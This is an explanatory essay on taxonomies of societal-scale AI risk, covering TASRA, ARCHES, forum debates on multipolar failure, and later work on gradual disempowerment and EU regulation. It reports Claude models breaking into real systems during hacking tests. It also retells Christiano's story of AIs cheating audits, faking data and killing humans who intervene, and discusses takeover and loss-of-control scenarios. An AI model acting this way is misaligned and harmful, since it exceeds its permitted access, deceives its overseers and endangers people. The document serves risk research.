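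TASRA uses the term "willful indifference" for cases where the creators know about a risk and carry on for profit or influence. In its example, a fictional company called X-corp automatically tests changes to its product and finds that it gains users when people using the product create problems for one another that only X-corp can solve. Some employees object, and one manages to bring in an outside auditor, who can't make sense of the testing system and finds no fault. The proposed remedies are industry norms with outside enforcement, continuing checks on how products affect people, and AI that humans can interpret.

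Critch and Russell tell no story about criminal weaponization, since anyone can imagine a delivery drone carrying explosives. They propose a way to release useful software without letting people repurpose it. Suppose a program describes photographs, and its makers don't want anyone using it to track individuals. They could add a check that rejects pictures of people, then scramble the combined program so that nobody can remove the check. Cryptographers had a theory of how to do this securely, but in 2023 the methods were too slow to be practical.

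States with strong laboratories of their own could get around such protections. For this case, TASRA suggests, as a long shot, that AI might help countries make peace, and it proposes a game as a first research project. Alice can see the goal of a video game, but only Bob, on the other side of the world, has a controller, and he can't see the goal. Alice can send messages suggested by an AI mediator without penalty, but she loses points for writing her own. The team's score is Bob's score in the game minus the points Alice loses, so the mediator does well by saving Alice effort without misleading Bob. In a harder version, both players have goals and the mediator proposes contracts between them.

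TASRA acknowledges that a mediator good at closing deals may not be fair. Two people with different beliefs can both be glad to make a bet, although only one of them can be right to expect a gain. A mediator could close a treaty the same way, by finding terms that both sides accept but one will regret.

### What changed since ARCHES

The tree has the same basic plan as a classification in ARCHES, published three years earlier. There, Critch and Krueger sorted the ways people might deploy misaligned prepotent AI, meaning unstoppable AI whose effects humanity could not survive. As in the tree, they first asked whether a single team was primarily responsible. *TASRA* does not list ARCHES among its references, so the matches below are an interpretation.

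| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Closest type in Critch and Russell, 2023 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: Uncoordinated development | 1: Diffusion of responsibility | The later type also covers whole industries |
| 1b: Unrecognized prepotence | 2: Bigger than expected | The technology need not be unstoppable |
| 1c: Unrecognized misalignment | 3: Worse than expected | Harm short of extinction counts |
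| 1d: Involuntary deployment | No single match | An accidental leak fits Type 2; theft may fit Type 5 or 6 |
| 1e: Voluntary deployment | 4, 5 and 6 | Indifference and malice are now separate, and malice is divided between criminals and states |

In 2020 most of the questions were about what a development team knew and whether it consented to the deployment. The 2023 tree is about accountability more generally, and the accountable group can be an army or a social movement. The tree no longer has a separate branch for one cause of disaster that had worried Critch and Krueger, in which a person or an AI system uses morally confusing arguments to talk well-meaning developers into a terrible decision.

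The economic story also moved, from a background condition in ARCHES to the main illustration of the first type of harm in *TASRA*.

### Testing the tree

Every harm gets a place because each question has only two answers. Critch and Russell say that Type 1 is a "hedge" in case the other five leave something out. But Type 1 covers very different cases. The later questions, about what creators expected and intended, apply only to unified creators, so ten companies that each knowingly contribute to a disaster count as the same type as ten that contribute unknowingly.

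The decision tree gives a single answer only after someone has decided what counts as "the technology." The Production Web as a whole has no single creator, so it is a case of diffuse responsibility. But if one software vendor sees where things are heading and keeps selling, that vendor's product is a case of willful indifference. Both answers are reasonable, but the first suggests the need for an institution that can see the whole economy, while the second suggests outside scrutiny of the vendor.

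Who counts as a creator can also be unclear. Developers of delivery-drone software don't intend to hurt anyone, so a bomber who adapts it is a criminal creator only if adapting software counts as creating it. Otherwise the attack is an unexpected repurposing, which the paper lists under "bigger than expected."

A recent case raises both difficulties. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The harm was far from societal, so the tree doesn't strictly apply, but we can ask how we would classify the same events on a larger scale.

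Anthropic created the models, which suggests a unified creator. But if the technology includes the faulty test, two organizations created it, and perhaps neither is primarily accountable. Anthropic presumably expects its models to affect society, but it expected a sealed test to affect nobody, so the case looks like a lab leak ("bigger than expected"). If we answer that the company expects its models to pose a substantial risk, which is a good reason to test them, the case counts as willful indifference. That label seems wrong for a company that was looking for dangers. It would also apply to an AI executive who signed the 2023 statement about extinction and kept building, however careful their company was.

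In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, since they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The new conclusion changed what engineers needed to fix, but not who had created the models or what those people had intended, so a tree that sorts risks by accountability can't replace an investigation of the system itself. Each run also involved one copy of a model working alone, so we can learn little from the incidents about the interactions that most worried Critch.

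### Later taxonomies

Researchers who classify AI risks have mostly used *TASRA* as one source among many. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built a database of such classifications, *The AI Risk Repository*, which has since grown to 74 documents. They found *TASRA* relevant to four of their 24 categories: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. They did not count it under multi-agent risks, although that category includes cascading failures among interacting systems, which is a fair description of the flash crash. This may be because they coded risks as each source presented them, and *TASRA*'s short definition of Type 1 is about scattered creators rather than interacting systems. Only 7% of the documents in the database cover multi-agent risks.

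*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes *TASRA* as focusing on stakeholders rather than categories of risk. That is accurate, and it makes *TASRA* less useful to a regulator, who can't tell from the label "worse than expected" whether to measure unemployment or pollution.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use a different tree in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to classify ways that AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. *TASRA* has no separate category for an AI's own intention. A system that turned against its well-meaning makers would probably count there as "worse than expected."

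Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional killing resembles the Production Web but adds politics. Robots gain legal rights and win elections, and humans become a minority of both consumers and voters. Farmland is then used for solar panels because machines are better customers than humans. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions. They argue that preventing such an outcome requires someone to have the power to do so, and that who should have that power is a political question.

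### Oversight in 2026

The global overseer that Critch and Russell wanted would raise that question immediately. As of late 2026, no law appears to have created one. The European Union's AI Act is probably the nearest thing. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) call it the most comprehensive AI regulation to date but say it was not written with agents in mind.

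The Act's rules on reporting serious incidents show the difficulty. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in European Commission draft guidelines (2025), covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes certain harms, whether directly or indirectly. "Indirectly" could cover a long chain of events, but somebody has to trace the chain back to a system. In a flash crash, every algorithm may be working as its owner intended. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticized the reporting rules for this kind of gap in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also lists transparency across chains of actions by several parties as a compliance problem specific to agents.

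The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Because the office would hear from many developers, it could notice a pattern that none of them had seen, though only after something had gone seriously wrong. But *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* notes that the Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This definition poorly fits a danger that comes from many weaker systems acting together.

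Some of the existing checks depend on companies' cooperation. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching its own records, and later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It also agreed to let METR, an independent research group, investigate. Scrutiny of one company is useful, but it can't show how that company's systems interact with everyone else's.

Somebody can be responsible for preventing a danger that nobody in particular created. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Other dangerous industries back up such responsibility with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. The study calls comparable mechanisms for AI "nascent or absent" and adds that, without outside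 constraints, the actors most responsible have structural reasons not to act.

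## 2021 to 2026: could this happen if each AI system were aligned?

The comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* became a long argument about alignment. Critch's critics accepted that competition could push companies to automate, but doubted that this would end in extinction if each company's AI did what its owners wanted.

### What happened to the shareholders?

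Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the disasters in the stories happened because the AI systems were misaligned in the usual sense, meaning that the management assistants and the DAOs weren't serving their own users and owners. Christiano agreed and asked why a company would roughly maximize production, as in the Production Web, if its machines were aligned with its shareholders. Competition explains why companies produce and reinvest a lot, but not what they do with the proceeds. An aligned company could automate just as fully, trade just as fast, and spend its wealth the way its shareholders wanted. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as to secure electricity for its factories.

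Another commenter pointed out that companies already try to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as serving their shareholders' good. A shareholder can own valuable shares and still lack safe drinking water.

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, while Critch saw it as a matter of degree. He expected researchers to find ways to make systems more aligned, but not perfectly aligned, and thought it unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1. Small gaps compound, as in his 2020 calculation about a million operations. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. This calculation treats every decision as a separate chance of disaster, with nobody correcting mistakes along the way. Christiano was happy to discuss degrees of alignment but thought the systems in the story weren't even approximately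 aligned with their shareholders.

So Critch described how a well-aligned system might still lead to disaster. At first, an automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, whose advice keeps it aligned. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to make decisions without meeting first. Even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement (Critch suggests antitrust law as one obstacle). On this account, the executive is following instructions, and the disaster comes from a bargaining failure between the boards.

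Christiano was not persuaded. He called a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day, while drifting further from what the owner wants, "a paradigm example of being misaligned." He argued that an assistant that behaves well only while somebody is checking has the fault that alignment research is meant to remove.

A third commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different check-ins. If a few people can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned and Critch's description seems fair, but Christiano's seems fair if the correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

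### The boards' choice as a game

We can make the disagreement more precise with a game. Two rival boards each decide whether to keep their check-ins. The payoffs are made up, and they cover everything a board cares about, including control of its company. Board A's payoff is listed first.

| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops check-ins** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

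If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. A does better by dropping them either way, and so does B. Both therefore drop their check-ins and get 2, when they could have had 3 by keeping them, which is the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

Christiano disputes the payoffs of 2. If the chief executive is really aligned, it keeps serving the board after the meetings stop, so the board loses nothing important. Both boards would then get 3 or more by dropping the check-ins, so there would be no dilemma.

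Kosoy also objected to the assumption that the players can't make a deal. She granted that systems aligned with different users might interact in ways that leave everyone worse off. But if each user has an aligned AI, the users can ask these systems to design more cooperative ones. An uncooperative AI would also have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought there was even a small chance that others would do the same. She found it plausible that cooperation reduces to single/single alignment in this way, though she wanted more research on it. Critch worries that the boards may give up control before anyone reaches such a deal.

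The game leaves out extinction. If two boards both knew that dropping the check-ins would kill everyone, the 2s would become terrible payoffs, and a board would rather lose business than join its rival in dropping them. With thousands of companies, however, one board's restraint hardly reduces the danger, so each board is again tempted to drop the check-ins. Critch's story therefore works only if there are many companies or the boards can't foresee the outcome.

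Christiano also thought the story conflicted with Critch's earlier claim that reliability decides when companies deploy a product. In the story, companies adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable. Critch answered that reliability only has to reach a threshold. He expected companies to settle for systems reliable enough to give them an edge over their rivals, a lower standard than the reliability needed for an economy that keeps humans alive.

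### The cost of keeping humans around

Christiano thought that even if caring about people slowed a company down, the effect would be too small to matter. He imagined an owner who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%, and estimated that the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold.

His estimate holds up roughly, if we assume that everyone earns the same return and that nobody loses wealth to taxes or war. The exact figure depends on how the gap in saving compounds:

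- If the gap counts once each time the economy doubles, the owner's share shrinks by a factor of 0.95/0.99 per doubling. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings, and (0.95/0.99)^13.3 ≈ 0.58.
- If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900, which leaves 0.69 of the original share.

In both cases the owner is thousands of times richer than before, with plenty left to pay for food and clean air. Christiano added that taxes usually move more than this from high savers to low savers. He thought war and insecure property rights were more obvious ways for competition to do harm, and we can learn little about those from a small difference in saving rates.

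Critch agreed that keeping humans around would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried that groups that neglected human values could gain an early advantage. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values. A subculture within the first starts to put efficient business ahead of those values, gradually enough that nobody organizes to stop it. The first culture becomes more productive and threatens the second, which tolerates a similar subculture in order to keep up. Because both subcultures simply want more production, they find it easier to cooperate with each other than their parent cultures do.

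Christiano asked why the subculture would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. He also doubted that the two subcultures would cooperate. An American widget company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, and selling them would also benefit the United States. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies with human-friendly owners could make the same deal, so this doesn't show why the production-maximizers would win. Christiano asked for a concrete example of the special cooperation Critch had in mind, but the thread ended without one.

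### Great powers with honest advisers

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, doubted that governments would stand by. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's annual output of over $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated in these countries. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If alignment worked well enough that their AI advisers didn't lie to them about an approaching catastrophe, their leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Because so few powers were involved, they could reach an agreement and use their combined strength to enforce it on others.

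In the game above, a government could impose a penalty worth 2 points for dropping check-ins. The payoffs for dropping them would fall from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 0, so each board would do better to keep its check-ins whatever the other did.

Shulman said this could fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned AI advisers, but probably wouldn't. Still, he expected reasonably good single/single alignment to remove most of the danger. He thought competition mattered mainly because it leads people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom.

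Critch asked Shulman for a probability and offered his own. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology in a race to the bottom this century, until humanity involuntarily died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single system or group would take over the world. He said both estimates had been considerably higher three years earlier, before computer scientists began to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments began to press for regulation.

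Honest advisers can also be wrong. One commenter retold the Flash War with military AI systems that mean well but are bad at bargaining. They persuade their leaders that threatening automatic retaliation is the safest strategy, and the threats set off a war that nobody can stop. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much power to such incompetent systems. He thought an AI trusted with nuclear weapons should at least be able to forecast the risk of using them this way.

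The commenter answered that leaders may see a system outperform them at many tasks and wrongly assume it is also better at this one. Once the war begins, they may fear that taking back control would slow them down and make them lose. This seems to me the best argument in the thread that a disaster could happen without ill-intentioned or disobedient machines, although it relies on leaders being seriously mistaken about what the machines can do.

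### Two failures at once

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, AI runs the factories, the investments and the army, and humans can no longer follow the details, so they train it on results. Early systems learn to cheat. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and in a war game the drones let the enemy take a city while humans receive messages from it that all is well.

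People fix each problem by adding sensors, audits and penalties, and for years life gets better. But the systems are learning to keep people from reporting trouble rather than to prevent it. Watchdog programs still give warnings, but nobody can tell which are real. Eventually, machines seize the data centers, replace the incoming data with pictures of good news, and stop or kill humans who try to intervene.

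Christiano didn't think this was the most likely future. For the story, he assumed that alignment would be harder, and that society would handle AI more competently, than he expected. He also said that every machine in the story was misaligned, because each sought outcomes that humans would later judge to be good, whether or not they were. He didn't attribute the failure to helpful machines interfering with one another.

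Yet competition matters in Christiano's story too. For a long time, people understand enough to shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and there is no deal with China to stop together. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought Critch's story and Christiano's were much alike. He thought each needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if either failure became much less serious. Critch agreed.

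The remaining question was which research to prioritize. Shah guessed that an additional technical researcher would usually do more good in alignment, but thought the person's own interests mattered more. Critch wanted newcomers to consider multi/multi delegation, which hardly anyone who worried about extinction was studying. He said he wasn't asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields.

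Critch and Russell's 2023 version of the Production Web answers part of the criticism. Its companies pick up their goals by imitating human business leaders, which explains where the bad goals come from. But a company that sacrifices its owners' lives for market share is still misaligned with them, as Kosoy and Christiano had said. The new version also allows for a shutdown, as Shulman's argument would suggest, but it doesn't explain why governments with good advice would wait until shutting down meant decades of hardship.

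### Humans who accept extinction

In October 2024, Critch gave a different answer in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a post about why he had started a healthcare company. He put the chance that humanity fails to survive the development of AI at about 85%. That combines a 35% chance of losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems with an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control after that, with the last people dying by 2050. These outcomes are separate, so if humanity survives the first danger, the chance of dying from the second is 50/65, or about 77%.

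| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual loss of control among many actors** | At least 10%, this century | 50%, by 2050 |
| **Sudden loss of control** | At most about 3%, for a takeover by one actor | 35%, for one of the first AGI systems |

The rows don't match exactly, because people could lose control of an early AGI system without one actor taking over. Even so, Critch had become far more pessimistic about both dangers.

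He calls the gradual process "industrial dehumanization," and it works much like the Production Web. Critch expects this to happen because some people will accept it. He uses "successionism" for the view that machines may replace humanity within our lifetimes and that this is all right, and he expects between 1% and 10% of humans to go along with it. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way. (That is an impression, not a survey.)

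This avoids Kosoy's original objection. The machines can be perfectly obedient, because the people giving the orders don't mind if humanity dies out. Critch had made a similar point in 2021, when he described the members of his efficient subculture as misaligned with humanity's survival but their technology as aligned with them. He was now glad that others were working on obedience, which he thought would help with the first danger but not the second. In an earlier post, *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, he had argued that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity, and that researchers also need to think about who will use their work.

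But the new answer loses what made the 2021 stories frightening, which was that nobody in them had to want, or even accept, the result. If extinction depends on a small minority who accept it, it matters a good deal who carries out the process, and the other 90% or more have a strong reason to stop them. One commenter made this point, adding that AI could help the majority see the danger and agree on a policy in time.

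Critch's remedy is to protect industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Strong companies in these industries would lobby for policies that keep their customers alive. He calls this "regulatory capture" on behalf of humanity. His own company, HealthcareAgents, collects patients' medical records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for appointments. In the same post, he says he had concluded by about 2016 that multipolar risks would be even more neglected than unipolar ones, because they are harder to turn into concrete problems.

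A commenter asked how humans could keep such favorable rules without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that they would have to keep some of that power. His 15% chance of survival is roughly his estimate of the chance that they will. A healthcare company may be good in itself, but it's hard to see how it would hold back a machine economy that no longer needed human customers.

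### Gradual disempowerment

Other researchers have since studied the gradual version of the risk specifically. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes people handing control to AI systems bit by bit. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and no group is large enough to stop the process. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) examines how this could happen as AI becomes part of politics, the economy and culture, without any system deliberately taking over. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, was one of the project's mentors.

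Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* proposed that everyone could have an aligned AI representative to look after their interests, much as Shulman had proposed honest advisers for governments. One reply was that governments already have excellent scientific advice about climate change and still do too little. Shulman had anticipated this comparison in 2021. He thought leaders facing their own imminent deaths would behave as they had with nuclear weapons, which they have so far avoided using on one another, rather than as they do with climate change.

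The right comparison may depend on the stage of the process. For years, each loss of control would be small and profitable, like another year of emissions. By the time leaders could see that their own lives were in danger, they might need the cooperation of companies they no longer controlled. Shulman's argument works best if the advisers can forecast the danger early and leaders believe them while it is still easy to act.

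The number of powerful actors also matters. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes, after a discussion with readers, that humanity could probably survive several human-controlled superintelligences if only a handful of governments had them. This is close to Shulman's view. The "alignment revolution" that Critch predicted in 2020 would create a very different world, in which companies sell powerful systems to everybody.

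In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, Ammann (2026) is more hopeful about a world with many actors. Ammann takes the danger of "competitive erosion" seriously, but doubts that human values are always a handicap in competition. Honesty, for example, makes agreements easier to reach, and groups that cooperate well may outcompete groups that don't.

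Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because people can't find the right partners, work out what they want, settle on terms or check that others keep their word. Ammann thinks aligned AI representatives could make all of this much easier. The representatives would also need shared infrastructure, such as tamper-evident sensors and computer hardware that lets rivals verify one another's claims. A coalition with these tools could use its gains to strengthen its defenses and make membership attractive, until even a powerful AI would choose to join it rather than attack it.

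This is close to what Critch wanted from research on bargaining, and it adds some practical detail to Kosoy's suggestion. One reader thought coordination might be even easier, because two rival powers could have their AI systems design a third system whose top priority would be enforcing their treaty. Ammann's plan depends on defense being easier than attack. She guesses that it is, but says that if it isn't, there may not be much anyone can do.
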